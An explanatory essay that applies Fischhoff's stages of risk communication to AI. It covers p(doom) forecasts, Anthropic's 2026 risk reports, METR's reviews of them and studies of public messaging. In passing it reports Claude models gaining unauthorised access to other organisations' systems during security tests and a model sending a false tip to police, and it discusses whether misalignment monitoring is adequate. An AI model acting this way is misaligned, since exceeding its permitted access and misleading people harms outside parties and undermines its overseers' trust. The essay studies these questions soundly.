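# Fischhoff's stages of risk communication and how AI risk is explained to the public

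## What did Fischhoff's 1995 paper say?

Risk communication is the exchange of information and views about a risk among the people who create, study, regulate and bear it. It became a field of research and practice in the last quarter of the twentieth century, largely around chemical plants, nuclear power, medicines and pollution, where experts who thought a hazard was small repeatedly found that members of the public disagreed. Companies that train AI models, and the governments that oversee them, now face a similar task. *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (1995), a nine-page essay by the American decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff, is one of the field's most cited accounts of how organisations learn to communicate risk and the mistakes they make along the way.

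Fischhoff took his doctorate in psychology under Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, two founders of the modern study of human judgement, and has taught at Carnegie Mellon University since 1987. He later chaired the risk communication committee that advises the US Food and Drug Administration. In a profile by Marcellus (2025), *Supporting People Facing Difficult Decisions with Baruch Fischhoff*, he calls himself an optimist about how well people make hard decisions. That optimism is evident throughout the 1995 essay, in which he responds to conflicts between experts and the public by first examining what the experts did.

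Fischhoff wrote the essay for a June 1994 symposium in Annapolis, Maryland, on what government agencies needed from risk communication. Chess, Salomone and colleagues (1995), in *Results of a National Symposium on Risk Communication*, report that the practitioners and researchers there concentrated on bringing outsiders' concerns into agency decisions, communicating with communities of different races and incomes, and evaluating whether these efforts worked. The essay appeared the next year in *Risk Analysis*, the flagship journal of the Society for Risk Analysis. Fischhoff became the society's president in 2003.

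The paper opens with an analogy to "ontogeny recapitulates phylogeny", the old biological idea that a growing embryo passes through the forms of its evolutionary ancestors. Fischhoff saw something similar in risk communication. Every year some industry or agency discovers that it has a risk problem, and it then tends to repeat, in order, the errors that the whole field made over the previous twenty years. He calls these errors intelligent because they made sense to the people who first made them, which is also why they tempt newcomers. They can do lasting harm, because an organisation that has badly damaged relations with its audience may never fully repair them.

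### The seven stages

Fischhoff sums up each stage in a sentence that begins "All we have to do is" and ends with a different strategy. The first strategy is to "get the numbers right". Experts at this stage say nothing to the public, usually because they see nothing to discuss. They know the technology best, professional pride and fear of liability both push them to keep its risks down, and the job looks finished once a formal risk analysis comes out satisfactorily. Often it is, since the risks of many enterprises never attract attention. But if they do, outsiders may read the earlier silence as concealment, and the experts then have to defend an analysis that Fischhoff calls "disciplined guesswork". Analysts combine observations, expert judgement and a model, and they leave real problems unsolved, such as how a plant's operators will behave or how far results in animals apply to people.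 Fischhoff also complains that some analysts want the rights of science without its responsibilities, including independent peer review.

Managers who discover that nobody trusts them to work in private tend to respond by releasing their figures ("tell them the numbers"). Fischhoff finds this touching and forthright, but it seldom works, because the managers release the estimates nearly as the analysts produced them. Some readers conclude that the experts are out of touch, and others that they are being obscure on purpose. Suspicious readers adjust the estimate up or down to offset the bias they assume it contains.

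Clearer presentation would not fix all of this, because a risk estimate also contains value judgements. Suppose one hazard kills ten people a year who would each have lived another eight years, and another kills three who would each have lived another sixty. The first is worse if we count deaths (ten to three), but the second is worse if we count lost years of life (180 to 80). Measurement cannot settle which count is right. Early research on risk perception found that experts and laypeople could agree on how many people a technology kills in an average year and still disagree about how risky it is, possibly because laypeople give more weight to the chance of a catastrophe. Scientists can study how large that chance is, but Fischhoff argues that how much weight it should get is a matter of public policy.

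The obvious next step is to "explain what we mean by the numbers". An honest explanation includes the uncertainty, which audiences are not prepared for. People who have only heard confident experts may take a stated uncertainty for evasion, or infer that one scientist's guess is as good as another's. Fischhoff's example is climate change, where the estimates of the most and least worried scientists overlapped considerably, but people sometimes debated the issue as if anything could be true. The first communicator to admit the uncertainty may get the blame for complicating matters. Communicators also tend to explain too much. Fischhoff thought that even the US Surgeon General's AIDS brochure failed the test of "why are they telling me this?"

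Fischhoff's remedy is to choose the facts that bear on a decision, and his example is a doctoral project by Jon Merz at Carnegie Mellon. Merz studied carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a narrowed artery in the neck. He built an explicit model of the patient's choice, assumed a rational patient, and calculated how much learning about each possible side effect would change the expected value of the choice. In an invented example, the operation is worth 4 points more to a patient than leaving the artery alone. A 10% chance of a complication with a loss of 2 points lowers that advantage by 0.2, so the patient would choose the operation whether or not they heard about the complication. A 5% chance of a complication with a loss of 100 points lowers it by 5, so a patient who knew about it would decline the operation. Merz found that only a few of the many possible side effects made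 a practical difference. Fischhoff concludes that physicians should hide nothing, but that their first duty is to make sure patients understand those few.

Merz's method suits people who have a well-defined choice and lack only some figures. Many people instead want to know how the hazard works, so that they can operate a machine, keep an eye on a local factory or follow a public debate. Fischhoff and his colleagues developed the mental models approach for them. Researchers first draw an influence diagram, a chart of the factors that create and control the hazard as science understands them. They then interview people, using both open and structured questions, to learn what they believe about the hazard. The researchers compare these beliefs with the chart to see which are correct, which are mistaken and what is missing, and write the message accordingly. The procedure is slow, but it lets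 them find out what the public fails to understand instead of guessing.

Communicators who lose patience with explanation often turn to comparison: "show them that they've accepted similar risks in the past". They compare an unfamiliar risk with a familiar one so that people judge the first by the second. It is fair to ask people to be consistent, but most comparisons show little because people consider a risk together with its benefits. Someone can sensibly accept a large risk that brings a large benefit and refuse a small one that brings none. The people who make the comparison also usually have an interest in the answer. Typically, the promoter of a technology tells the public that its risks are no greater than those of something they already do.

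Fischhoff supports the point with a manual for managers of chemical plants, Covello, Slovic and Sandman's *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (1988), which the Chemical Manufacturers Association published. It supplied comparative data but repeatedly warned, in capital letters, that using them for risk comparisons "can severely damage your credibility". Peter Sandman has since explained that the client mainly wanted the data, and that he and his co-authors wrote the rest of the manual to soften them. He concedes that later research has not supported every conclusion in the chapter on comparisons, but he stands by its advice on the worst kind, which compares a risk that angers people with one that does not. Fischhoff's own evidence is thin, as he cites the "anecdotal experience" of practitioners that comparisons are unpopular. His stronger argument is the logical one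 that a comparison of risks leaves out the benefits. He also disputes the complaint that a public which refuses a small risk must be demanding zero risk. He allows that people may overlook a small benefit, but says this is a different error from an unreasonable aversion to any risk.

Once communicators admit that benefits matter, they try to "show them that it's a good deal for them". Fischhoff considers this progress because it requires an organisation to hire people who can estimate benefits and to acknowledge that the public has a right to compensation, perhaps in jobs, tax relief or a reduction in some other risk. The exercise sometimes reveals that the deal is bad, and sometimes leads managers to redesign the project so that each exposed person gets an acceptable trade.

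Benefit estimates again raise problems of uncertainty and hidden values, and they add framing effects, in which people judge equivalent facts differently because of the wording. A payment looks worse as a "sure loss" than as an "insurance premium". A health programme looks better when its sponsors count the lives it will save than when they count the lives that will still be lost. A rise in risk from 0.000001 to 0.000002 can be described as a doubling or as one extra chance in a million, and people may demand quite different compensation depending on the description. The time span also matters. If each car trip carried a one-in-four-million chance of death, a driver might not bother with a seat belt for the next one, but over 40,000 trips the chance adds up to about 1%. No wording is neutral. A communicator may innocently choose the flattering frame because it makes sense to them, and still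 look manipulative to an audience that later hears the other one.

By this stage the content may be good, but people may still reject it because they judge the speaker before they study the message. Fischhoff therefore adds "treat them nice". People want respect partly as a matter of taste and partly because they fear that those who disrespect them are also shutting them out of the decision. Fischhoff notes that in risk disputes, calling troublesome citizens incompetent is the classic way to dismiss them. Training helps with condescending language, cluttered charts and missing summaries, and with a nervous delivery that an audience could mistake for guilt. But a polished presentation makes things worse if the substance is missing and the audience notices.

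Courtesy can also offend when it looks like an attempt to soften up the opposition. Fischhoff writes that such courtesy "respects the public's ability to prevent solutions, but not to create them." The last strategy, "make them partners", gives the public an active part. One reason to do so is that residents know where they go, what they eat and how long they shower, all of which determine their exposure to a pollutant. Their doubts about an official evacuation plan may also rest on a sound sense of how people like themselves behave. Asking the public early also lets its concerns shape which data the analysts collect. A factory might invite its neighbours in to learn about its work and offer them places on a standing advisory committee.

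Making the public partners has its own drawbacks. People who are invited to take part may learn of dangers they had never imagined. If they are invited only after a quarrel has begun, each side will already have learned to attack any study whose results it dislikes. Fischhoff also observes that many disputes about risk are really about how people have been treated. People who feel that a company or agency has treated them shabbily find that their resentment gives them no legal standing, while a complaint about a risk does.

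The eighth line in the essay's table of stages is "All of the above". Later strategies build on the earlier ones and do not replace them, so an organisation needs both to get its numbers right and to consult the public.

### Capacity, performance and better conflicts

Fischhoff closes with a distinction from developmental psychology between capacity, the ability to carry out a task, and performance, the use of that ability. An organisation may have learned every lesson in the sequence and still put out a careless message, through sloppiness or because the effort seemed too great. Readers therefore cannot tell from a poor message alone whether its author lacked the skill or did not use it, and the two problems have different remedies. Fischhoff compares communication to insurance, a fixed cost that can prevent a larger loss and is easiest to justify when the possible loss is catastrophic.

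Fischhoff says that success does not mean agreement. Risk communication should not "paper over situations where people are getting a bad deal", and the best outcome he can imagine is "fewer, but better conflicts". Some conflicts end because they rested on misunderstanding, and others never start because the owners of an unacceptable project redesign or abandon it. The conflicts that remain are about real issues. By this standard, a campaign that calmed the public about a dangerous technology would be a failure even if it polled well.

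### Does the sequence hold up?

Fischhoff himself calls his history "quite speculative" and says that nobody had systematically documented the field's past. He gives no dated cases of organisations moving from one stage to the next. The psychologist Glynis Breakwell later described the stages as "unsubstantiated empirically". *Risk Perception and Communication, Plugged‐In* (Warren and Duckett, 2026) repeats her phrase in an otherwise admiring reassessment.

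Others who lived through the same years gave similar accounts. In *The Four Stages of Risk Communication*, Sandman (1991) described organisations that first stonewall, then tell the public why it is wrong, then learn to hold a dialogue, and finally become organisations for which dialogue comes naturally. In *Three Phases in the Evolution of Risk Communication Practice*, Leiss (1996) described a phase that emphasised the technical management of risk, a phase of persuasion, and a third in which institutions accepted that they had to do both properly. All three accounts broadly describe a move away from calculation done in private, but they differ on the number of steps and where the process ends. Because they are recollections from within one fairly small profession, they only weakly confirm each other.

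Chess (2001), in *Organizational Theory and the Stages of Risk Communication*, argues that outside pressure caused much of the change that Fischhoff attributes to learning. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, chemical manufacturers lost public legitimacy and took up risk communication as one way to regain it. Chess adds that companies also conform to the norms of their sector, so one may adopt a practice without first going through a crisis. If so, newcomers need not repeat this history, though they may copy the form of a practice without the skill behind it.

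Risk communication did not develop the same way in every field. Balog‐Way, McComas and Besley (2020), in *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, point out that histories of communication about medicines start from other events, such as a 1997 declaration on drug safety information and the rise of informed consent, and rarely mention the disputes over technology that shaped Fischhoff's generation. They conclude that the field will never have a single historical narrative.

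Researchers also disagree about whether practice has advanced at all. Kasperson (2014), in *Four questions for risk communication*, wrote that after nearly thirty years of research, the practice of companies and government agencies seemed little changed in many respects. Bostrom (2014), in *Progress in risk communication since the 1989 NRC report*, answered that there were advances on several fronts, including new ways of engaging the public and efforts to communicate uncertainty. Warren and Duckett mostly side with Kasperson. They think many practitioners still work within the three stages that concern numbers, and cite many health authorities' messages during the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. They base this on observation and earlier commentary, and no one has surveyed organisations stage by stage. If they are right, this is evidence against seeing the sequence as a natural process of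 growth, because so many organisations have stayed near the beginning for decades.

Fischhoff's stages are best defended as lessons rather than a law of development. He calls them a "current best guess", and even his analogy to the biological theory of recapitulation is looser than it looks, because biologists no longer accept that theory in its strict form. Readers have still often treated the list as a procedure. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a European food-safety report, presents the stages as seven things to do in order. COMPASS's *The Science of Science Communication* (2013), a commentary for scientists who speak to the public, advises them to master "each fallacy in turn". Fischhoff partly invited this reading by remarking that it is hard to reach a new stage before mastering the earlier ones.

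Warren and Duckett think that reading the stages as a procedure does harm, because it makes partnership look like a refinement to add once the technical message is perfect. They propose moving partnership to the start, although their own revised table puts it second, after getting the numbers right. They also object that the phrase "make them partners" implies that the experts own the decision and may choose to share it. The objection is fair, but it doesn't undermine the individual lessons, some of which have better support than others. Framing effects rest on experiments, the case against comparisons on logic and anecdote, and the case for partnership partly on a view of what people in a democracy owe one another.

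### Use on AI so far

Warren and Duckett count almost two thousand citations of the essay, but nobody appears to have published a stage-by-stage assessment of how AI companies, researchers or governments talk about risk. The closest use is in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on chatbot warnings that cites the essay once in passing and draws more on the mental models approach. A related paper, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), criticises summary cards for AI systems that give the likelihood and severity of a harm but include little about the uncertainty. Warren and Duckett mention AI mainly as a new tool for communicators and as an open question for the field. Placing an AI communicator at a particular stage is therefore an interpretation of the evidence, not Fischhoff's own judgement.

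Each stage can be read as a question for the communicator. Because the strategies accumulate, the communicator has to answer all seven, and a good answer to a later question does not make up for a bad answer to an earlier one.

| Strategy | Question to ask of the communicator |
|---|---|
| Get the numbers right | Can independent outsiders check how it reached its estimates? |
| Tell them the numbers | Does it publish the estimates, with their uncertainty and the definition of harm behind them? |
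| Explain what the numbers mean | Has it tested whether its audience understands the few facts that bear on their own decisions? |
| Show that people have accepted similar risks | Does the comparison help people to judge the risk, or only press them to accept it? |
| Show that it is a good deal | Do the people who bear the risk get a benefit that still looks worthwhile under a different wording? |
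| Treat them nice | Is there a substantive answer underneath the courteous manner? |
| Make them partners | What has it changed because of something the public told it? |

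## Do the numbers about AI risk inform the public?

The public hears two kinds of estimate of how dangerous AI is. One is a person's estimate of the probability, often called p(doom), that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The other is an AI developer's rating of the risk from its own models, usually a word such as "low", given in a risk report. Fischhoff's first three strategies are to get the numbers right, publish them and explain them. People who estimate p(doom) mostly fall short on the first, because they have no method that an outsider could check. Developers do set out an argument for their ratings, but they keep much of the evidence private.

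### Estimates without an agreed method

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on these figures. They start from the principle that a state must give people a reason for restricting their freedom. A forecaster whose number is used to set policy must therefore be able to justify it to a sceptic, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do so.

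The first way to estimate a risk is to count past cases, as a car insurer does with the accidents of similar drivers. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases. Forecasters have tried substitutes such as the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but these give no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second way is to reason from a trusted model. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises. No such theory exists for technical progress and government. Estimates of extinction by AI therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

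Judgements of AI risk vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and specialist forecasters tried to persuade one another, but few participants changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median "superforecaster", someone with training and a good record in predicting world events, put it at 0.38%.

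A good record on other questions does not show whose estimate of AI risk to trust, as an example from Narayanan and Kapoor illustrates. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, and those probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. One always reports the truth. The other never goes below 1%, and so gives a one-in-a-million event a probability ten thousand times too high. The two disagree on only about one event in a hundred, and then by no more than a percentage point, so their average scores are almost identical. With a floor of ε = 0.01, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or about a hundred million, under the logarithmic scoring rule. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes on the order of 1/ε⁶, or about a trillion. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the probability of rare disasters this much for a whole career without anyone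 being able to detect it from the scores.

They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives unsure forecasters a reason to raise their estimates, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens.

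Defenders of forecasting reply that the usual alternative to a number is a vaguer word. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers will differ about how small a "negligible" risk is. Nuclear escalation has little more of a track record than AI catastrophe, yet governments have to plan for it. Publishing numbers also lets others see when forecasters change their minds, and by how much.

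A reader commenting on the essay made a more damaging objection. If the evidence is too poor to support an estimate of 10%, it is also too poor to support the essay's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. The essay sets aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger, on the ground that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. This argument gives no evidence that the estimates are too high.

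Their narrower claim still holds. The "disciplined guesswork" in a chemical plant's risk analysis at least rests on observations and a model that other analysts can criticise. A probability of AI catastrophe has neither, so an outsider who disagrees with it cannot find the error. By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan, with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were calling AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still thought that human and organisational change would determine how quickly AI had its effects, and they called societal resilience the most neglected defence. A government can work on resilience without first agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

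### A verdict of "low"

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its second risk report in August 2026. The 186-page report covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. One of the report's main subjects is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filtering for chemical and biological dangers.

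Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case on misalignment into eight claims and grades most of them in words. For example, it rates severe misalignment that is both unknown and present throughout a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This is much more useful than a single p(doom), because a critic can accept one claim and dispute another. But readers can take the same words to mean very different probabilities. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60% will put the chance of unmitigated harm by this route at 0.4%, but the chance rises to 4% if they take "very unlikely" to mean 10%.

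The most thorough outside checks have come from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous report, from February, on the risk that its models could automate research and development. Anthropic had rated the risk of a resulting catastrophe as very low, partly because of a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and question wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

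The October review of the August report followed a similar pattern. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

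So "low" was probably the right word, but readers learned little from it about why the risk was low. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it will rise as they improve, but if it is low because the safeguards work, it may not. Because examples were withheld, someone who read only the public version would also have got too favourable a picture, at least of monitoring.

Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's reasoning, but only on terms the company sets. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, in what they describe as a relatively lightweight review. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear, but a reviewer that needs the company's permission to publish is less independent than a scientific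 referee.

### What the public learns, and when

A developer can fail to tell people the numbers by leaving out evidence or by reporting late. Anthropic left out evidence about how much AI speeds up its own research, which matters because faster research could leave less time to make each new model safe. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive access to private data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

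That reason is plausible, since evidence about what speeds up AI research could help a rival speed up its own. The agreement also let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its own findings depended on them, so readers at least know where the gaps are. That is better than the silence Fischhoff described, but readers still have to take the verdict on trust.

The public wording was also more confident than the private wording. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a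 factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was accurate as a central estimate, but Anthropic left out the uncertainty, which readers most needed to know about because the estimate was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

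Delay is harder to judge, because a company may report an incident late because it was reluctant to or because it did not know about it. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, disclosed this incident and reported that a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts had found no other case as serious.

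The public therefore learned of the January incident about eight months after it happened, but no more than about six weeks after Anthropic did. Most of the delay came from Anthropic not noticing the incident. Better monitoring might have shortened that part, but a promise of prompt disclosure would not have. Notably, the missing transcripts were discovered when the company was preparing material for an outsider.

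The people affected by a delay may not care which kind it was. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police had learned of it only after two months and that they called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had ended up as spam, so it did little practical harm. The police's complaint supports Fischhoff's warning that outsiders judge a company by its silence as well as by the size of the risk.

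Anthropic also had trouble explaining the security incidents. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back. The statement had some basis, because the tests had been connected to the internet by mistake. But when a company offers the more comfortable of two explanations and then retreats from it, its next explanation is harder to believe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that some of the critic's examples were mistakes, and Mowshowitz reads him as conceding that the letter could have been handled better.

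### "More than 10%" within a decade

In September 2026, an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe reached an unusually large audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed in a reply quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

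The statement is frank, and it is more precise than most because it names an outcome and a period. A year earlier, Amodei had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Windows Central reported this as a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all", although things could go very badly without everyone dying. Amodei's higher figure may not mean that he was more worried than Hubinger, since it covers a wider range of outcomes and has no deadline.

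Even so, a listener can make little use of Hubinger's figure without knowing the conditions it assumes. His sentence does not specify whether he assumed that companies carry on as they are or allowed for the chance that governments step in. For a voter, this matters more than the figure itself. Under the test that Merz applied to surgery, a fact is worth explaining if it could change a decision, and a decision about regulation depends on how far regulation would lower the risk. The case for a new law is much weaker if the law would lower the chance from 10% to 9% than if it would lower it to 2%.

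The basis for the figure is also thin. Hubinger gave the lack of a plan as a reason for concern, but according to GDN Online he did not spell out how AI might wipe out humanity. He said that the risk from existing models was low and that he was worried about what might come soon. This is consistent with Anthropic's risk report, which had rated the risk from its models as low less than a month before. The report covered models that existed by July, while Hubinger was talking about the next ten years. Someone who saw only the two headlines could reasonably have concluded that either the company or its scientist was not telling the truth. It was also unclear whether Hubinger was speaking for Anthropic, since he wrote "we" about the belief and "I personally" about the number. Fortune (2026) notes that his colleague Samuel Marks said he was not posting on Anthropic's behalf.

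The time span also affects how a risk sounds. If the yearly chance p is constant, then (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.9, which gives p = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. "One chance in ten within a decade" and "about one chance in a hundred each year" therefore describe the same risk, but the second sounds much milder. Different time spans can also make a smaller yearly risk sound larger. The more worried experts in the 2022 tournament, those at the upper quartile, gave 12% by 2100, which sounds worse than 10%. Spread over 78 years, that is about 0.16% a year, less than a sixth of the yearly rate that Hubinger's figure implies.

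Assuming a constant rate is convenient, but Hubinger's remarks suggest that it is wrong, since he puts most of the danger in models that do not exist yet. If the risk were zero for the first five years, a ten-year total of 10% would mean about 2.1% in each of the remaining five. A listener who divides the total evenly will therefore overestimate the danger now and underestimate it later.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* recommends presenting a probability as a range instead of a single value, comparing it with something familiar, and stating how strong the knowledge behind it is. Its example is a chance of between 25% and 50% that a model produces inaccurate information, which lies between the chance of getting two heads in two coin flips and the chance of getting heads in one. Hubinger's "more than 10%" has no upper limit and comes with no rating of the evidence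 behind it. That evidence is probably weak, and saying so would give people a reason to seek better evidence without implying that the danger is small. People can also interpret the same number differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered her estimate of 15% as a sign of optimism, which bewildered experts.

### Does more explanation help?

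Two studies from 2026 measured what happens when people hear more about AI risk. Zhou and colleagues studied an everyday risk, relying on a chatbot for health information. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes. The other four worked through a series of cards about particular risks, either general or specific to health, with or without an explanation of how chatbots produce errors. All the groups then viewed the same sample conversations.

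The cards reduced trust, which averaged 3.13 on a five-point scale among people who saw only the notice and 2.73 among those who saw cards, a little under half a standard deviation lower (d = −0.45). Health-specific cards lowered trust further. But the cards did not make people surer about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.97 with the notice and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with the notice alone, the cards raised reported confidence among people who knew more about AI and lowered it among people who enjoy analytical thinking less.

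The loss of confidence may have been an improvement for some participants, because among people who saw only the notice, those who understood chatbots least were the most confident. Zhou and colleagues measured how sure people felt and did not test whether they made better decisions. Explaining how the errors arise had no clear effect on trust or confidence, but the study did not fully test the mental models approach. The researchers took their content from published lists of AI risks compiled for researchers, developers and regulators. The full approach requires interviewing members of the public before choosing the content, to find out what they misunderstand.

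The other study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed the audience at a public event at Harvard in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions. The study matched 89 people's answers from before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%.

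That jump exaggerates the change, because respondents chose among seven bands and the median moved from the middle of one band (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people stayed in the same band. The audience was also far from typical. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their starting median was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Respondents had to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. This may have raised their answers, but it also gave the estimate the kind of condition that Hubinger's figure lacked. One of the two investigators was the speaker whose argument the audience had just heard, so some people may have felt pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll.

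Newcomers' answers changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and their confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, which is too few to show a trend. Kestin and Soares take the newcomers' greater confidence as a sign that the newcomers had updated their beliefs, but it would be equally expected if a persuasive speaker had won them over. The survey had no question about what people had understood, so its results cannot distinguish the two explanations. The newcomers became much surer after about an hour, whereas experts and superforecasters were still far apart on the same question after months of argument.

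## Do comparisons, promised benefits and a better manner win trust?

People who understand a risk estimate may still not accept the risk. Fischhoff's next three strategies are to compare the risk with others, to show people that they gain from it, and to treat them well. AI developers and officials have tried all three, and the public still distrusts the industry. Few comparisons are between AI and something that offers the same benefit, and promises of benefits tend to leave out who loses. The dispute over how to treat the public also differs from the ones Fischhoff described, because some of the people warning about AI are building it.

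### Comparing AI with other risks

The best-known comparison of AI with other risks came from people who wanted to raise concern. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. The statement, quoted in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), called for the danger of extinction by AI to be treated as a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fischhoff criticised promoters who compared their technology with a familiar hazard to make its risk look small, but these signatories compared AI with two of the most feared hazards.

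His objections apply only in part. The signatories were not asking anyone to accept a risk, so it matters less that they left out the benefits. They also compared how much attention the risks deserve, and gave no probability for any of them. A hurried reader could still conclude that AI is about as dangerous as nuclear war, a claim nobody has the evidence to support.

Looser analogies give no estimate of risk, but they imply a view about who should govern AI. According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on environmental regulation, people who compare AI to nuclear weapons mostly want arms control run by a small group of experts with security clearances. Those who compare it to electricity want governments to build infrastructure and leave innovators alone, and those who compare it to social media want rules on content and accountable platforms. The essay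 itself compares AI to PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals. DuPont's toxicologists linked PFAS to liver damage in rats around 1961, and the company suppressed the findings. This analogy favours regulators who watch for slow, cumulative harm. The essay acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because a small change can alter how safe an AI model is, and limits on a system that produces text raise questions of free expression.

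Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, thinks Amodei makes all AI sound unsafe by constantly talking about safety. Gioino recalls that by the 1930s airlines avoided advertisements showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work, because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security. After a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988, killing 270 people, the industry stopped using the word "safe" in its marketing.

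The advice overlooks why airlines can stay quiet about danger. Regulators certify their aircraft and official investigators publish the causes of crashes, so passengers do not depend on advertisements for this information. The public has no comparable source on AI, so a developer that followed the airlines' example would return to the silence of Fischhoff's first stage.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, makes a much better comparison. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and takes its human benchmark from the areas where it operates. Fischhoff's main objection, that comparisons ignore benefits, is much weaker here because a passenger gets much the same trip either way.

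Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) have reached a similar result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, but in Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers.

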